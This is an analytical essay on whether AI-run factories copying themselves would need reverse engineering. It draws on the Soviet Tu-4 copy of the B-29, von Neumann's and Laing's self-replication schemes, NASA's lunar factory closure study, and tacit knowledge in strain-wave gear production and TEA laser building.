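# Would an AI-directed industrial buildout need reverse engineering?

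## What reverse engineering recovers, and why an AI-run industry might not need it

An AI-directed industrial buildout is a rapid expansion of factories, robots, chips and power supply in which AI systems plan the work and increasingly carry it out through machines. No such buildout has happened yet. It interests researchers because robots and machine tools would make more robots and machine tools, and since the new machines could also do people's work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit output. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), human workers first wear cameras and microphones and follow an AI system's advice, and robots take over later. A whole set of factories would jointly reproduce itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Forethought tentatively estimates that the stock of robots would at first double in about a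 year, and Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar figure for physical output.

At that pace, a delay of a year or two is a serious setback. In the past, firms and states that obtained a product they could not make often faced such a delay while they worked out how the maker did it. Whether AI-run factories would face the same delay depends on what information they start with.

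Reverse engineering means studying a finished product to work out how to make it, without the maker's drawings or help. Design data are the drawings, models, material specifications, software and test limits that define what to make. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*, precise three-dimensional computer models have replaced paper blueprints, so a modern firm may well hold its design data in files that software can read.

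Process know-how is knowledge of how to make a product reliably: the machine settings, order of operations, fixes and tolerances that people learned in production. For an aluminium bracket, the design data specify the alloy, thickness and hole positions, while process know-how includes the speed at which the cutter starts to chatter and spoil the surface. Fortune (2026) describes factories waiting for the one person who knows how to do a job or program a cutting tool's path. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not put it into words, and sometimes cannot.

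A finished product preserves all this unevenly. Anyone can measure its shape, and chemical analysis will identify most of its materials. But the metal holds only faint traces of the furnace settings used to harden it, and no trace of the batches the foundry scrapped along the way.

### How the Soviet Union copied the B-29

On 29 July 1944 an American B-29 Superfortress, then the most advanced heavy bomber, made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. The Soviet Union, not yet at war with Japan, interned the crew and kept the aircraft. Two more B-29s landed intact that year, and Soviet engineers salvaged parts from a fourth that crashed. On 22 June 1945 the government launched a programme to reproduce the bomber exactly, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. Stalin gave the job to the designer Andrei Tupolev, cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev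 was already developing, and allowed two years. The first copy, the Tu-4, left the factory at Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). Soviet plants had built 847 by 1952, according to a Russian count in the Federation of American Scientists' web page *Tu-4 BULL*.

Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second on the ground for reference and left a third flying for tests. They measured, photographed, weighed and described every piece, then assigned it to a team to reproduce. According to Smithsonian magazine, the work covered some 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. A full-scale mock-up was ready by late summer 1946, more than a year after the order. Boeing, which had designed the B-29, already had drawings of all those parts.

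Inspection worked well for recovering the shape and weight of each part, its place in the assembly, and the routes of the wiring and hydraulic lines. It was even enough to reproduce the remote gun-control system, which used analog computers so that a gunner at one sighting station could aim turrets elsewhere on the aircraft. Western observers had thought this system was beyond Soviet industry, and the successful copy amazed Tupolev too.

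Materials were harder to reproduce, especially the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. Analysts could determine a material's composition, but Soviet plants had to change their standard techniques to produce an equivalent.

The standard thickness of the aluminium skin was easy to measure, at one sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 mm), but Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that dimension. To substitute another gauge, the engineers had to know how strong each part needed to be, which they could not learn by measuring it. They analysed the aluminium parts one by one and settled on skin between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick. The finished aircraft was only about one per cent heavier than the original. Boeing's stress calculations would have spared the engineers much of this work.

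Tolerances posed the same difficulty throughout. Three aircraft provide only a few samples of any dimension, and a good part does not show how much its dimensions could vary before it would fail. This helps explain why Stalin insisted on an exact copy. He feared that allowing one change would lead to many more, and it is reasonable to forbid all changes when a copier cannot tell which ones are dangerous.

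Manufacturing methods were the least accessible. Soviet industry could not make tyres as large as the landing gear required, so agents bought them on the war-surplus market in the West. Early Tu-4s suffered from runaway propellers, failing de-icers and landing gear that would not extend. For the engine, Tupolev avoided the problem. He did not demand a copy of the American Wright R-3350 and accepted a Soviet engine, the ASh-73TK, whose ancestry went back to Wright engines that Soviet factories had built under licence. A licence of that sort is a form of technology transfer, in which a product or process passes to a new producer with the owner's cooperation. So one of the most critical components of the most famous reverse-engineered aircraft owed a good deal to earlier help from its original maker. (It overheated at first, but so had the engines of the B-29.)

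Soviet engineers also had more than the aircraft themselves to work from. They had manuals from the interned aircraft and technical material collected by intelligence officers, and FAS lists a defector's claim that the Soviet Union held partial B-29 blueprints as early as 1943. With the aircraft alone, the work would presumably have taken longer. But missing information does not explain the whole two years. Engineers at the mills knew what thickness to roll but could not achieve it, and a complete set of drawings would not have enabled factories to make the tyres. Compulsion also sped up the work. More than 900 factories, institutes and other bodies took part, and their managers answered for missed deadlines to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. Without those powers, copying the aircraft might have taken much longer, while a more modern industry might have needed rather less time.

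### The argument in three premises

American manufacturers never faced Tupolev's problem with the same aircraft. Boeing built B-29s at Renton and Wichita, Bell built them at Marietta and Martin at Omaha, and neither Bell nor Martin had to dismantle a bomber to find out its shape, because they had the designer's drawings. An AI system that runs one factory and has to build a second is, on the face of it, in the American position. The argument that it would not need reverse engineering has three premises:

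1. Copying from finished articles is slow because information is missing.
2. A builder that copies its own plants already has that information.
3. The buildout consists of builders copying their own plants.

If all three hold, no time is spent reconstructing designs. The second factory would still need steel, machines and time to build.

Writers on fast industrial growth mostly assume something like this without arguing for it. Binder writes that growth would depend on how fast the machine economy "can copy itself", and he bases his calculation on production methods that American industry already uses. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise treat fully automating production as enough for machines to self-replicate. Binder comes closest to stating the assumption in part 5 of his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he sets scientific research aside as irrelevant to scaling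 up production "once we have the necessary designs". He adds in a footnote that once the robots exist, what remains is scaling up existing techniques.

However, he is writing there about robots that nobody has designed yet. He asks whether people would know what to build to replace human labour if they had AGI, by which he means an AI that can do the work humans can do. He answers that they probably would, because the remaining problems require engineering rather than new science. But even if people could create those designs, the builder of a given plant might not have the designs for everything inside it.

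The first of the two strongest objections to the argument is that much of what makes a factory work is not in its records, so a builder may not already have the information it needs to copy its own plants. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears and only the machines and textbooks remain. He says the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that by the time they run industry, AI systems may have learned the unrecorded knowledge in training, because automating the work is profitable, or may be capable enough to rediscover it by experiment.

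The other objection is that the builders would depend on machines whose designs belong to other firms or states. If so, the buildout would involve more than builders copying their own plants, even if their records of their own designs are complete. A robot factory, for example, may have perfect files on its robots but none on the grinding machine that finishes their gears.

The two failures would also call for different remedies. A builder with incomplete records of its own plant has to fill the gaps by asking its staff, watching the line or running trials. Reverse engineering in the ordinary sense would help it little, because a finished product preserves less of the process know-how than of anything else. A builder without the design of somebody else's machine can buy more of those machines, obtain a licence, or produce a clean-sheet design, a new design that does the same job without copying.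 If it can do none of these, it has to reverse engineer the machine, as Tupolev did.

### Whose plants?

The forecasts describe an economy that copies itself. But drawings belong to particular firms, so how much reverse engineering the builder could avoid depends on which firms' files it can access.

An AI company that sets out to build its own industry would start with its software, perhaps designs for chips and data centres, and little else. Cotra points out that Google designs its own AI processors, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC remains the bottleneck in fabricating such chips. The company could buy equipment, and Binder expects investors in such a boom to outbid everyone else for machinery. But a purchased machine normally arrives without its manufacturing drawings, so the buyer must go back to the seller for another. The same gap between having a design and being able to manufacture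 it appears in an older forum post, *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, which proposes a public library of robot designs with parts lists, 3D models and assembly instructions. A robot would use these to assemble copies of itself, but it would order the parts online and have no way to make the motors.

Buying whole firms gets the company further, because it also acquires their files and, for as long as they stay, their engineers. CUNY's *Silicon Valley sees America's factories as AI's next proving ground* (2026) reports that Jeff Bezos raised $100 billion to buy factories and automate them with AI. An AI company with that much money could become an incumbent in some industries by buying existing firms. It would still have to do the same in every industry that supplies the machines, or keep trading with the suppliers it did not own.

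A state with access to its domestic firms' records would start with far more, because it could give one AI system the files that steelmakers, machine-tool builders and chemical plants normally guard from one another. The quality of the files would limit the gain. *Factories learn and forget* argues that factories have produced useful data for decades without capturing them systematically, and a government can compel firms to hand over documents more easily than it can win the goodwill of the people who could fill the gaps. Its authority also ends at the border. Stalin could command every Soviet aircraft factory, but the drawings he needed were in the United States. A country that imports its chip-making machines today would have a similar gap in its records.

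The argument is strongest for an economy in which every incumbent uses AI to expand its own plants. A bearing manufacturer builds another plant from its own files, with its current engineers and a working line for comparison. It needs presses but not their drawings, because the press maker is expanding too and will sell it presses. Firms can order machines from each other without sharing designs. Binder's calculation fits this case best because it uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. Lee's thought experiment is also much weaker here, because the people with the unwritten knowledge have not disappeared and AI systems can learn from them during the expansion.

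Even then, the arrangement depends on every essential supplier growing about as fast as its customers, and on trade staying open. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy without imports or exports, but real national industries run partly on foreign equipment. A single slow supplier could hold back every plant that uses its machines, which would give its customers a reason to copy them. Cotra sees such a bottleneck beginning in chips, where AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity and she thinks TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two.

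## How a machine can copy itself from a description or by inspecting itself

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over time some have become far more complex. But there was good reason to doubt that machines could do the same. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of it as well as equipment for carrying out the plan. By that reasoning, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last.

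He worked out what information a builder must hold to copy its own plants, so his answer bears on the argument's second premise, that such a builder already has the information it needs.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966, edited by Arthur Burks), von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. One version has eight kinds of part. Four handle signals, and the others are a girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a welder and a cutter. The machine identifies a part by touching it. For example, a girder does not carry a signal, and a muscle contracts when stimulated.

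The machine itself consists of three devices:

- The constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine X and builds X from the loose parts. The description is a long chain, like a punched tape, and A uses it up while reading.
- The copier, B, takes a chain and turns it into two identical chains, without interpreting what is on it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order and releases the finished product.

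If φ(X) stands for the chain that describes X, the machine works as follows:

1. C starts B, which turns φ(X) into two copies.
2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one copy.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and cuts both loose.

The product is X + φ(X). Von Neumann then chose A + B + C as X. Given the chain φ(A + B + C), the machine produces another A + B + C with the same chain attached, which is everything the parent had at the start. The parent no longer has a chain, but Burks notes that it would keep one if B made three copies. This is not circular, because von Neumann had defined the three devices to work for any X before he chose this one.

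Another apparent obstacle is that a machine containing its own description should also contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann later set the theory on a grid of squares and calculated that a machine filling a rectangle of *a* by *b* squares needs a description at least 2*ab* + 12 squares long, so the description cannot fit inside the machine.

He got round this by using the chain twice. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it. The chain describes only the three devices, and the offspring gets its own chain from B, which can copy a chain of any length without being any larger. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, explain that living cells use DNA in the same two ways. They translate it to make proteins, and they copy it for the next cell.

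Von Neumann added a fourth device, D, to the description. The machine then makes a D along with a copy of itself, much as a factory could build another factory and also make goods for sale. A random change to the part of the description that covers D alters the product in every later generation, while a change to the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce.

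Von Neumann sketched the machine among floating parts only informally. His rigorous version uses the grid, where each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its neighbours' states. He died in 1957 with the design incomplete, and Burks finished it. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, the machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran the design on a computer until 1995, when Pesavento described a simplified version in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

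The theory proves that a machine can copy itself from a stored description without understanding the design. Von Neumann recommended that this description, stored as a chain, list the consecutive steps for building the machine and leave aside how the finished pieces fit together. In factory terms, the machine starts with some process know-how as well as design data.

James Thatcher showed in 1970 that a machine can copy itself from a description of its finished structure, provided it can convert that description into building steps. The conversion is simple when there are only a handful of operations, such as welding, cutting and pulling. Working out from a drawing how to cast a turbine blade without cracks is much harder.

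### Why he copied the description

Von Neumann's first reasons for copying a machine from a description, given in lectures in 1949, were practical. He thought any method of copying an object must first turn the object into a description and then build the new object from it, so starting with the description saves work. The parts of a real machine also connect in every direction, which makes it hard to keep track of which ones have been recorded. A description in the form of a chain avoids this problem because it can be followed from one end to the other.

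In the manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann gave a deeper reason. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to send it a signal and observe the response. In a working machine, that signal may set off other parts, so the machine changes during the examination. A chain does not react this way, and von Neumann wrote that "observing and copying presuppose an unchanging original". He also thought it very likely, but did not prove, that any method of copying a machine directly, without a description, would lead to a logical contradiction. He compared this to Richard's paradox, in which a definition refers to a list that includes the definition itself.

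Examining a machine can disturb it in practice too, which is why it helped Tupolev's engineers to have more than one B-29.

### Laing's scheme: reverse engineering oneself

In a series of papers between 1975 and 1979, Richard Laing described machines that reproduce without a stored description. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) details one of his schemes, in which the machine in effect reverse engineers itself. The machine begins with a built-in routine for making a few temporary devices. One of these, an analyser, moves over the original machine and identifies each component and its position. A second uses these findings to direct the building of an emitter, which writes out a description of the original. The machine then removes the temporary devices, builds its copy from the description, and destroys the description.

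Laing avoided von Neumann's difficulties by letting his machines recognise every type of component and reach every part without disassembly. Another of his schemes uses two identical machines, one running and one switched off. The running machine examines the other twice and builds one running copy and one switched-off copy. Because the examined machine is off, the inspection signals do not disturb it. Self-copying by inspection is therefore possible too, at least for machines designed to be easy to inspect.

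Real machines may not be able to inspect themselves fully. George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, accepted that self-inspection might work on a grid, or in a world where a sensor could identify each subassembly from its part number. But he objected to it for molecular machines, which would contain vast numbers of tiny parts. He could not see how sensors would reach the interior, which is most of the machine.

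Ordinary industrial machines are easier to inspect than that, but the objection still partly applies. A robot can open a gearbox and read the number on a bearing, which is enough to order another. If nobody will sell it one, it needs to know the structure of the steel to make one, and that structure is also interior in Friedman's sense. A laboratory would have to destroy the bearing by cutting it open to examine the steel's structure.

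Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian demonstrated copying by self-inspection on a small scale with a transistor circuit built on LEGO. The circuit stored no instructions for its own construction. Instead, it received observations of its own layout and used them to direct a robotic system that assembled a replica. They treated the robot as a tool and did not try to copy it, so the demonstration shows only that a machine can copy the visible arrangement of ready-made parts. It does not test whether sensors could recover enough information to make the parts.

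Where inspection works, it has an advantage over a stored description because it records the machine as it is now. Laing's method therefore passes on every change the machine has acquired, good or bad. If a technician stops a packing line from jamming by moving a sensor two centimetres but never corrects the drawing, a second line built from the drawing will jam. A line built by inspection will have the sensor in the right place, but it may also reproduce a worn guide rail and a badly fitted bracket.

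Peter Silcox warned that if a chance fault disabled the subsystem meant to stop a machine from evolving, all its descendants would lack that control. Freitas and Merkle conclude that designers should spread such controls through the machine, so that a copy without them would not work.

Freitas and Gilbreath suggest combining the two methods. A machine could compare its stored description with what it finds by inspecting itself, note the differences, and perhaps repair some of them. They judge that a stored program should probably be the main method for real machines, because the alternatives are more complex. Taylor also summarises several arguments that copying from a description is the better method in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*.

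An AI system running a factory would probably find inspection most useful for checking whether its files match the factory. If a technician had moved a sensor without updating the files, inspection would reveal the change. To learn whether the change was an improvement, the system would have to ask the technician or run the line with the sensor in each position.

### Where the parts come from

Both von Neumann and Laing assumed a supply of standard parts that behave exactly as described. Von Neumann's machine therefore never has to smelt the metal for a girder or deal with a muscle that is slightly too weak. He acknowledged that by taking the parts as given, "one has thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. He also left fuel and energy for later.

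How many instructions a machine needs to copy itself depends on how finished its parts are. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of robots that are complete except for one missing fuse each. The first robot picks up a fuse and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work, so in a trivial sense the first robot has reproduced. It needs only a very short program because its neighbour was already almost fully built. At the other extreme, a machine that built its copy from a hot gas of mixed atoms would need instructions for everything.

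The amount of information a builder needs therefore depends on what it can buy. A robot maker's files may be enough for a firm that buys motors and bearings, but may lack much of what a firm would need to make those parts itself. A builder that lost a supplier would need more information, even if its own plant had not changed.

The team that developed the fuse example proposed tests that would remove this outside help in stages. A robot arm would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, and the copy would have to make another copy to show that the ability had passed on. Next, the system would make some other products from supplied parts. It would then have to work from metal bars and sheets, which meant building the machines that make the parts. Finally, it would start from ores and soil. The team expected each of the last two stages to be much harder than the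 one before. According to Freitas and Merkle, NASA never funded the work.

### The lunar factory and closure

The team belonged to a NASA summer study held at the University of Santa Clara in 1980. The study's leaders wanted to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but the head of NASA, Robert Frosch, insisted that somebody consider it. Four participants, including Laing, then formed their own team.

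One of the team's designs begins with a 100-ton "seed" factory that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots bring soil to a chemical plant, which extracts useful elements. Other sections cast and cut parts and assemble them into new machines beneath a canopy of solar cells.

The team estimated what equipment the seed would need to make 100 tons of its own components in one year. The mass was a trial value, roughly the payload that four Apollo missions could have taken to the Moon. The one-year replication time was an assumption too, so the study gives no independent support to Forethought's estimate that the stock of robots would at first double in about a year. The study's growth table also counts two calendar years for every working year. On that schedule, there would be 512 seeds after ten working years if each seed built its own replica, and 12,367 if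 all the existing machines cooperated on each new seed.

A more lasting contribution was the team's treatment of closure, the degree to which a self-copying system can supply everything its own copy needs. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into three requirements:

- Matter closure: the system can obtain and process all the materials, and make all the parts.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough energy, in the right forms.
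- Information closure: it can command and control every process involved in building the copy.

Adding a machine to make a missing part can lengthen the list of parts a factory must make. A factory that cannot make bearings needs a bearing grinder, which contains parts that the factory may not be able to make either. If each part on the list requires, on average, less than one new part, the list eventually stops growing. With an average of one half, for example, it ends at about twice its original length. If the average is one or more, the list never stops growing. Even with a complete list, the factory must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

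Team member Georg von Tiesenhausen and W. A. Darbro had proposed a 20-year development programme in *Self-replicating systems* (1980). They argued that a finite set of machines must be able to make every machine part, because existing machines contain a finite number of parts and one machine can make several kinds. That set may still be very large, and according to the NASA report, nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

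Friedman offered American industry as proof that closure is possible, since its factories together can make more factories. This is reasonable evidence that closure is possible for an economy with human workers and a wide range of industries. The argument is safer for the world as a whole than for one country that imports some of its machines, and it does not show that a much smaller system could do the same.

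Earlier preliminary studies of particular production tasks in space had found that a manufacturing system could supply 90 to 96 per cent of its own needs, though the systems studied did not copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent are called vitamin parts, the few parts that a nearly self-copying system must obtain from outside. Freitas and Merkle explain that the name comes from a comparison with people, who can reproduce but cannot make vitamin C. Typical examples are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. A present-day list might also include reducers, the precision gearboxes in robot joints.

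Vitamin parts suit a lunar factory because they are light. Friedman pointed out that 96 per cent closure would mean sending only a twenty-fifth as much material from Earth, and that it makes little sense to send many tons of chip-making equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. On Earth, transport weight matters much less than whether someone will supply the parts. A percentage of total mass is also a poor guide to the knowledge required, because the missing 4 per cent may include the components whose designs and manufacturing methods are hardest to obtain.

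The last few per cent can be expensive in materials as well. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram it produced. For a chemical element *n*, the figure is

R*ₙ* = O*ₙ* / (E*ₙ* × I*ₙ*)

where O*ₙ* is the element's share of the product, I*ₙ* is its share of the soil, and E*ₙ* is the fraction the process recovers, which the team took to be 93 per cent. If an element makes up 1 per cent of the product and 0.1 per cent of the soil, the factory must process almost 11 kg of soil per kilogram of product. The element with the highest figure determines the amount for the whole factory.

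On these assumptions, three mixes of materials all passed 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kg of soil. Full closure took 45 kg for the lunar factory, which used 18 elements, but 2,984 kg for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent. If imports were not acceptable, the designers would have to fit the factory to the materials at hand. An exact copy of an existing plant cannot be adapted in this way, because it needs the same materials and suppliers as the original.

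### How much information is enough?

The NASA report estimates that describing the seed would take about 272 billion bits of computer memory, or 34 gigabytes, which a cheap memory card can now hold. About 100 billion of those bits are for a map of the landing site made from orbit, which isn't part of the machines' design. Most of the rest describe the section that makes parts and the robots that assemble and repair things. The team called the numerical values for its components crude estimates, and nobody had written the files. The total suggests that storage would not be a problem, but it doesn't show how long it would take to work out what to store.

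Complete files would not be enough for information closure either. The seed's computers would also have to schedule production, inspect the results, direct repairs and respond at once to emergencies. A drawing of a furnace does not include instructions for handling a batch of ore that contains more sulphur than usual. If people on Earth had to make such decisions, the factory would have only partial information closure.

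Freitas and Merkle argue that complete information closure is possible because computer viruses copy themselves without supervision, and they note that the description of a self-replicating system can take up less than a million bits. But a virus runs on a computer that somebody else built and that carries out each instruction almost perfectly. Like von Neumann's floating machine, the virus has the advantage that its parts behave as described. Factory materials and equipment vary, and at present it is largely the staff who notice and correct for the variation.

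## What a factory's records leave out

Much of what factory staff do to correct for this variation is missing from the files. Following a single part through production is one way to judge how much. The gear in a robot's joint is a good example to follow because a buildout would need it in enormous numbers.

An electric motor spins fast but weakly, while a robot's arm has to move slowly and with force. Many robots convert one to the other in a single compact stage with a strain wave gear, also called a harmonic reducer. Its central part is the flexspline, a thin steel cup with teeth around the outside of its rim. The cup sits inside a rigid ring with teeth on its inner surface. An oval plug, the wave generator, turns inside the cup and pushes the rim outward, so its teeth mesh with the ring's at two opposite places. The cup usually has two fewer teeth than the ring, so each turn of the plug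 turns the cup backward by two teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the motor turns 200 / (202 − 200) = 100 times for each turn of the joint.

Every point on the rim bends outward twice per turn of the motor. At 2,000 turns a minute, that makes 4,000 bends a minute, and the steel has to survive this for years.

### From drawing to finished gear

EMAG's *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers*, a guide from a machine-tool maker, gives the sequence and tolerances for making the cup but not what operators adjust by experience. Those adjustments differ between plants, so the ones in this example are only illustrative.

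The drawing gives the cup's dimensions, the number and shape of its teeth, and the permitted error in each. Some of the engineering behind it is in other files. Because the cup bends in use, teeth that look right on a bench may meet badly in the joint, so designers make them slightly barrel-shaped along their length, which is called crowning. *Application of finite element analysis for the strain wave gear tooth surfaces* reports that strain wave gears lack the established theory, design codes and software that ordinary gears have. It describes a computer model of the bending cup, used to calculate the crowning, and a planned experiment to check the model by showing where the teeth touched. A factory that kept the drawing but lost such a model could still cut the teeth, though it would have trouble choosing the crowning for a cup of another size.

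The drawing also names the alloy. EMAG's example is SNCM 439, a steel with nickel, chromium and molybdenum, which reaches a hardness of 38 to 42 on the Rockwell C scale after heat treatment. The steel mill supplies a certificate of composition with each batch but doesn't disclose how it melted and cleaned the steel. Those details matter because a speck of slag can start a crack in a part that bends so often. A buyer may have learned to avoid one mill's bars without writing down why.

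After rough turning on a lathe, the cup is heat-treated. The written recipe lists hardening, tempering at high temperature, a bath of liquid nitrogen and a second tempering at low temperature. If an outside firm does this work, the gear maker may have the recipe but not know how the firm loads its furnace. Loading matters because thin cups warp easily, and an experienced operator might leave one hot corner of the furnace empty although no instruction mentions it.

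The fixture that holds the cup for tooth cutting is as critical as the cutter. The cup's wall is less than a millimetre thick, and an ordinary clamp would squeeze it out of shape. EMAG uses a mandrel, a rod that fits inside the cup and expands under hydraulic pressure to grip it evenly. If the wall is thicker on one side, it stretches unevenly, and teeth cut accurately on the stretched cup will be wrong once the mandrel is released. The factory therefore hones the bore to a precise, round finish beforehand. The finished cup may wobble by no more than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as it spins. EMAG allows the mandrel 3 to 5 micrometres, so a mandrel at its limit could use up the whole allowance. A metal chip left in the bore also spoils the grip. The work instruction will tell the operator to clean the cup, but the operator may recognise a badly seated one by touch.

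A hob, a cutter shaped like a screw, then cuts the teeth while the cup turns in step with it. The machine's program contains the speeds and the crowning. Two suppliers hold other information. Some hobs are custom-made, and the profile the toolmaker gives a hob determines part of the tooth's final shape. The machine maker supplies control software that corrects small irregularities in the motors, and EMAG describes its version only as a "special compensation strategy". Operators might judge from the sound of the cut when a hob is wearing out.

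Inspection leaves the best records. Instruments measure the pitch, profile, alignment, concentricity and thickness of the teeth, and the factory can store every reading, which shows which cups passed. An experienced inspector may also recognise a pattern in the errors and tell the operator to check the mandrel, but the factory probably keeps no record of that conversation.

A fitter assembles the gear from the cup, its ring and its wave generator. EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots* describes the wave generator as turned, milled and ground in a single setup. An assembly sheet lists the parts, the grease and the limits for play and friction. The bearing and the grease probably come from suppliers whose recipes the gear maker does not have. The fitter might try several wave generators in a cup and keep the one that turns most smoothly. If the sheet records only that the gear passed,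 a new plant that assembles parts at random may reject many more gears without knowing why.

These gaps have five different causes:

- **Never recorded.** Nobody wrote the fact down, perhaps because nobody thought it mattered. The empty furnace corner is an example.
- **Out of date.** Operators may have slowed the hob after a change of cutting oil, while the stored program keeps the old speed.
- **Held by a supplier.** The information exists, but the steel mill, toolmaker or machine maker has it.
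- **Reason lost.** The recipe includes an extra hour of tempering, and nobody remembers that it cured a fault in a steel the factory no longer buys. The next plant will copy the hour, and its engineers will not know whether they can safely drop it.
- **Hard to put into words.** The operator can feel that a cup has seated badly but cannot say what the feeling consists of.

Only the last cause involves knowledge that people may be unable to write down.

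### What people know but cannot tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of such knowledge. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and his main examples were skills such as cycling. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small movements but attends to the ride as a whole. If she concentrated on the separate movements, she would ride worse.

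Polanyi accepted that researchers can film a skilled person and identify some of the movements, but he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered each movement still has to find the knack of combining them. Similarly, an experienced operator can tell a trainee to press the cup on until it feels firm, but the trainee has to discover what firm feels like.

It is less clear whether Polanyi thought anyone could ever state the rules behind a skill. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge* distinguishes a weak reading, that people can follow rules without knowing them, from a strong one, that nobody could specify the rules. He seems to have wanted both, but *Tacit Knowledge* concludes that the weak reading is more consistent with the rest of his work. Polanyi wrote that expert judgement survives in science and technology only where nobody has replaced it with a measurement.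 On that view, the operator's ability to hear a worn hob stays tacit until someone fits a vibration sensor that detects the wear as well as the operator does.

Part of the question for a factory, then, is whether its instruments can replace such judgements. But a study of laser builders found that people also fail to pass on plenty of knowledge they could have stated.

### The laboratories that built the TEA laser

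*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) follows British laboratories as they tried to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. In earlier lasers, the current tended to arc at higher gas pressures instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 with electrical pulses too short for an arc to form, but kept the laser secret until 1970. The equipment cost a modest £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

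In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two belonged to the government and five to universities. He interviewed their scientists and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

Published papers were available to everyone. A note in *New Scientist* appeared in January 1970 and a fuller article in June, and about thirteen papers a quarter then cited that article. Collins does not list what each laboratory had read, but he does report how builders fared with different sources of help:

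| What the builders relied on | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers, preprints and internal reports alone | Several attempts, all unsuccessful |
| Someone who had all the details but had never built the laser | Two reported attempts, both unsuccessful |
| Visits to, calls to or staff from a laboratory with a working laser | All the successful transfers, often after early failures |

Four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved someone working at the source laboratory or moving from it. Even contact with a group that had a working laser did not guarantee success. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to operate, and gave up.

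In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one detail missing from the papers. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show how long the wires should be, so people who worked from it naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. The laser did not work because the long lead had too much inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

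A laboratory could also lose time by treating an unimportant detail as critical. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 by not consulting its neighbours. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Similarly, a gear maker given a tolerance without the reason for it may reject usable parts or buy a grinding machine it does not need.

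The study is good evidence that these papers were not enough, but weaker evidence about a factory's own files, since the papers served a different purpose. Collins thought the early papers were published mainly to claim priority, and a scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that an article never contains enough for others to repeat the work. Competing laboratories also withheld information, for instance by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. A firm has good reason to write more helpful instructions for its own staff. Collins also thought the laser was probably an unusually clear case, because the technique was new and nobody had learned it as a student.

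However, secrecy cannot explain the whole result, because even the successful laboratories did not know which details mattered. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. An American laboratory planned to follow an unusually detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers, but still telephoned the authors first to check the tolerances. Industrial transfers made with full drawings are a closer comparison to a factory that copies itself.

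Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unstated because someone keeps a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. As an example, he argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how much a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

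He concludes that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, which their teachers could have explained if someone had known to ask. He thinks people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit too. He could foresee no way to do this for collective knowledge, though he was writing before today's language models, which pick up many unwritten conventions from text. A gear factory probably depends less on collective knowledge than a bakery does. A test rig can show whether a joint holds its position under load, although judging how much noise people will tolerate from a robot beside them is closer to the baker's problem.

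Most of the gaps in the gear maker's files are therefore relational in Collins's classification. People could in principle fill these gaps, but they would need to find them first.

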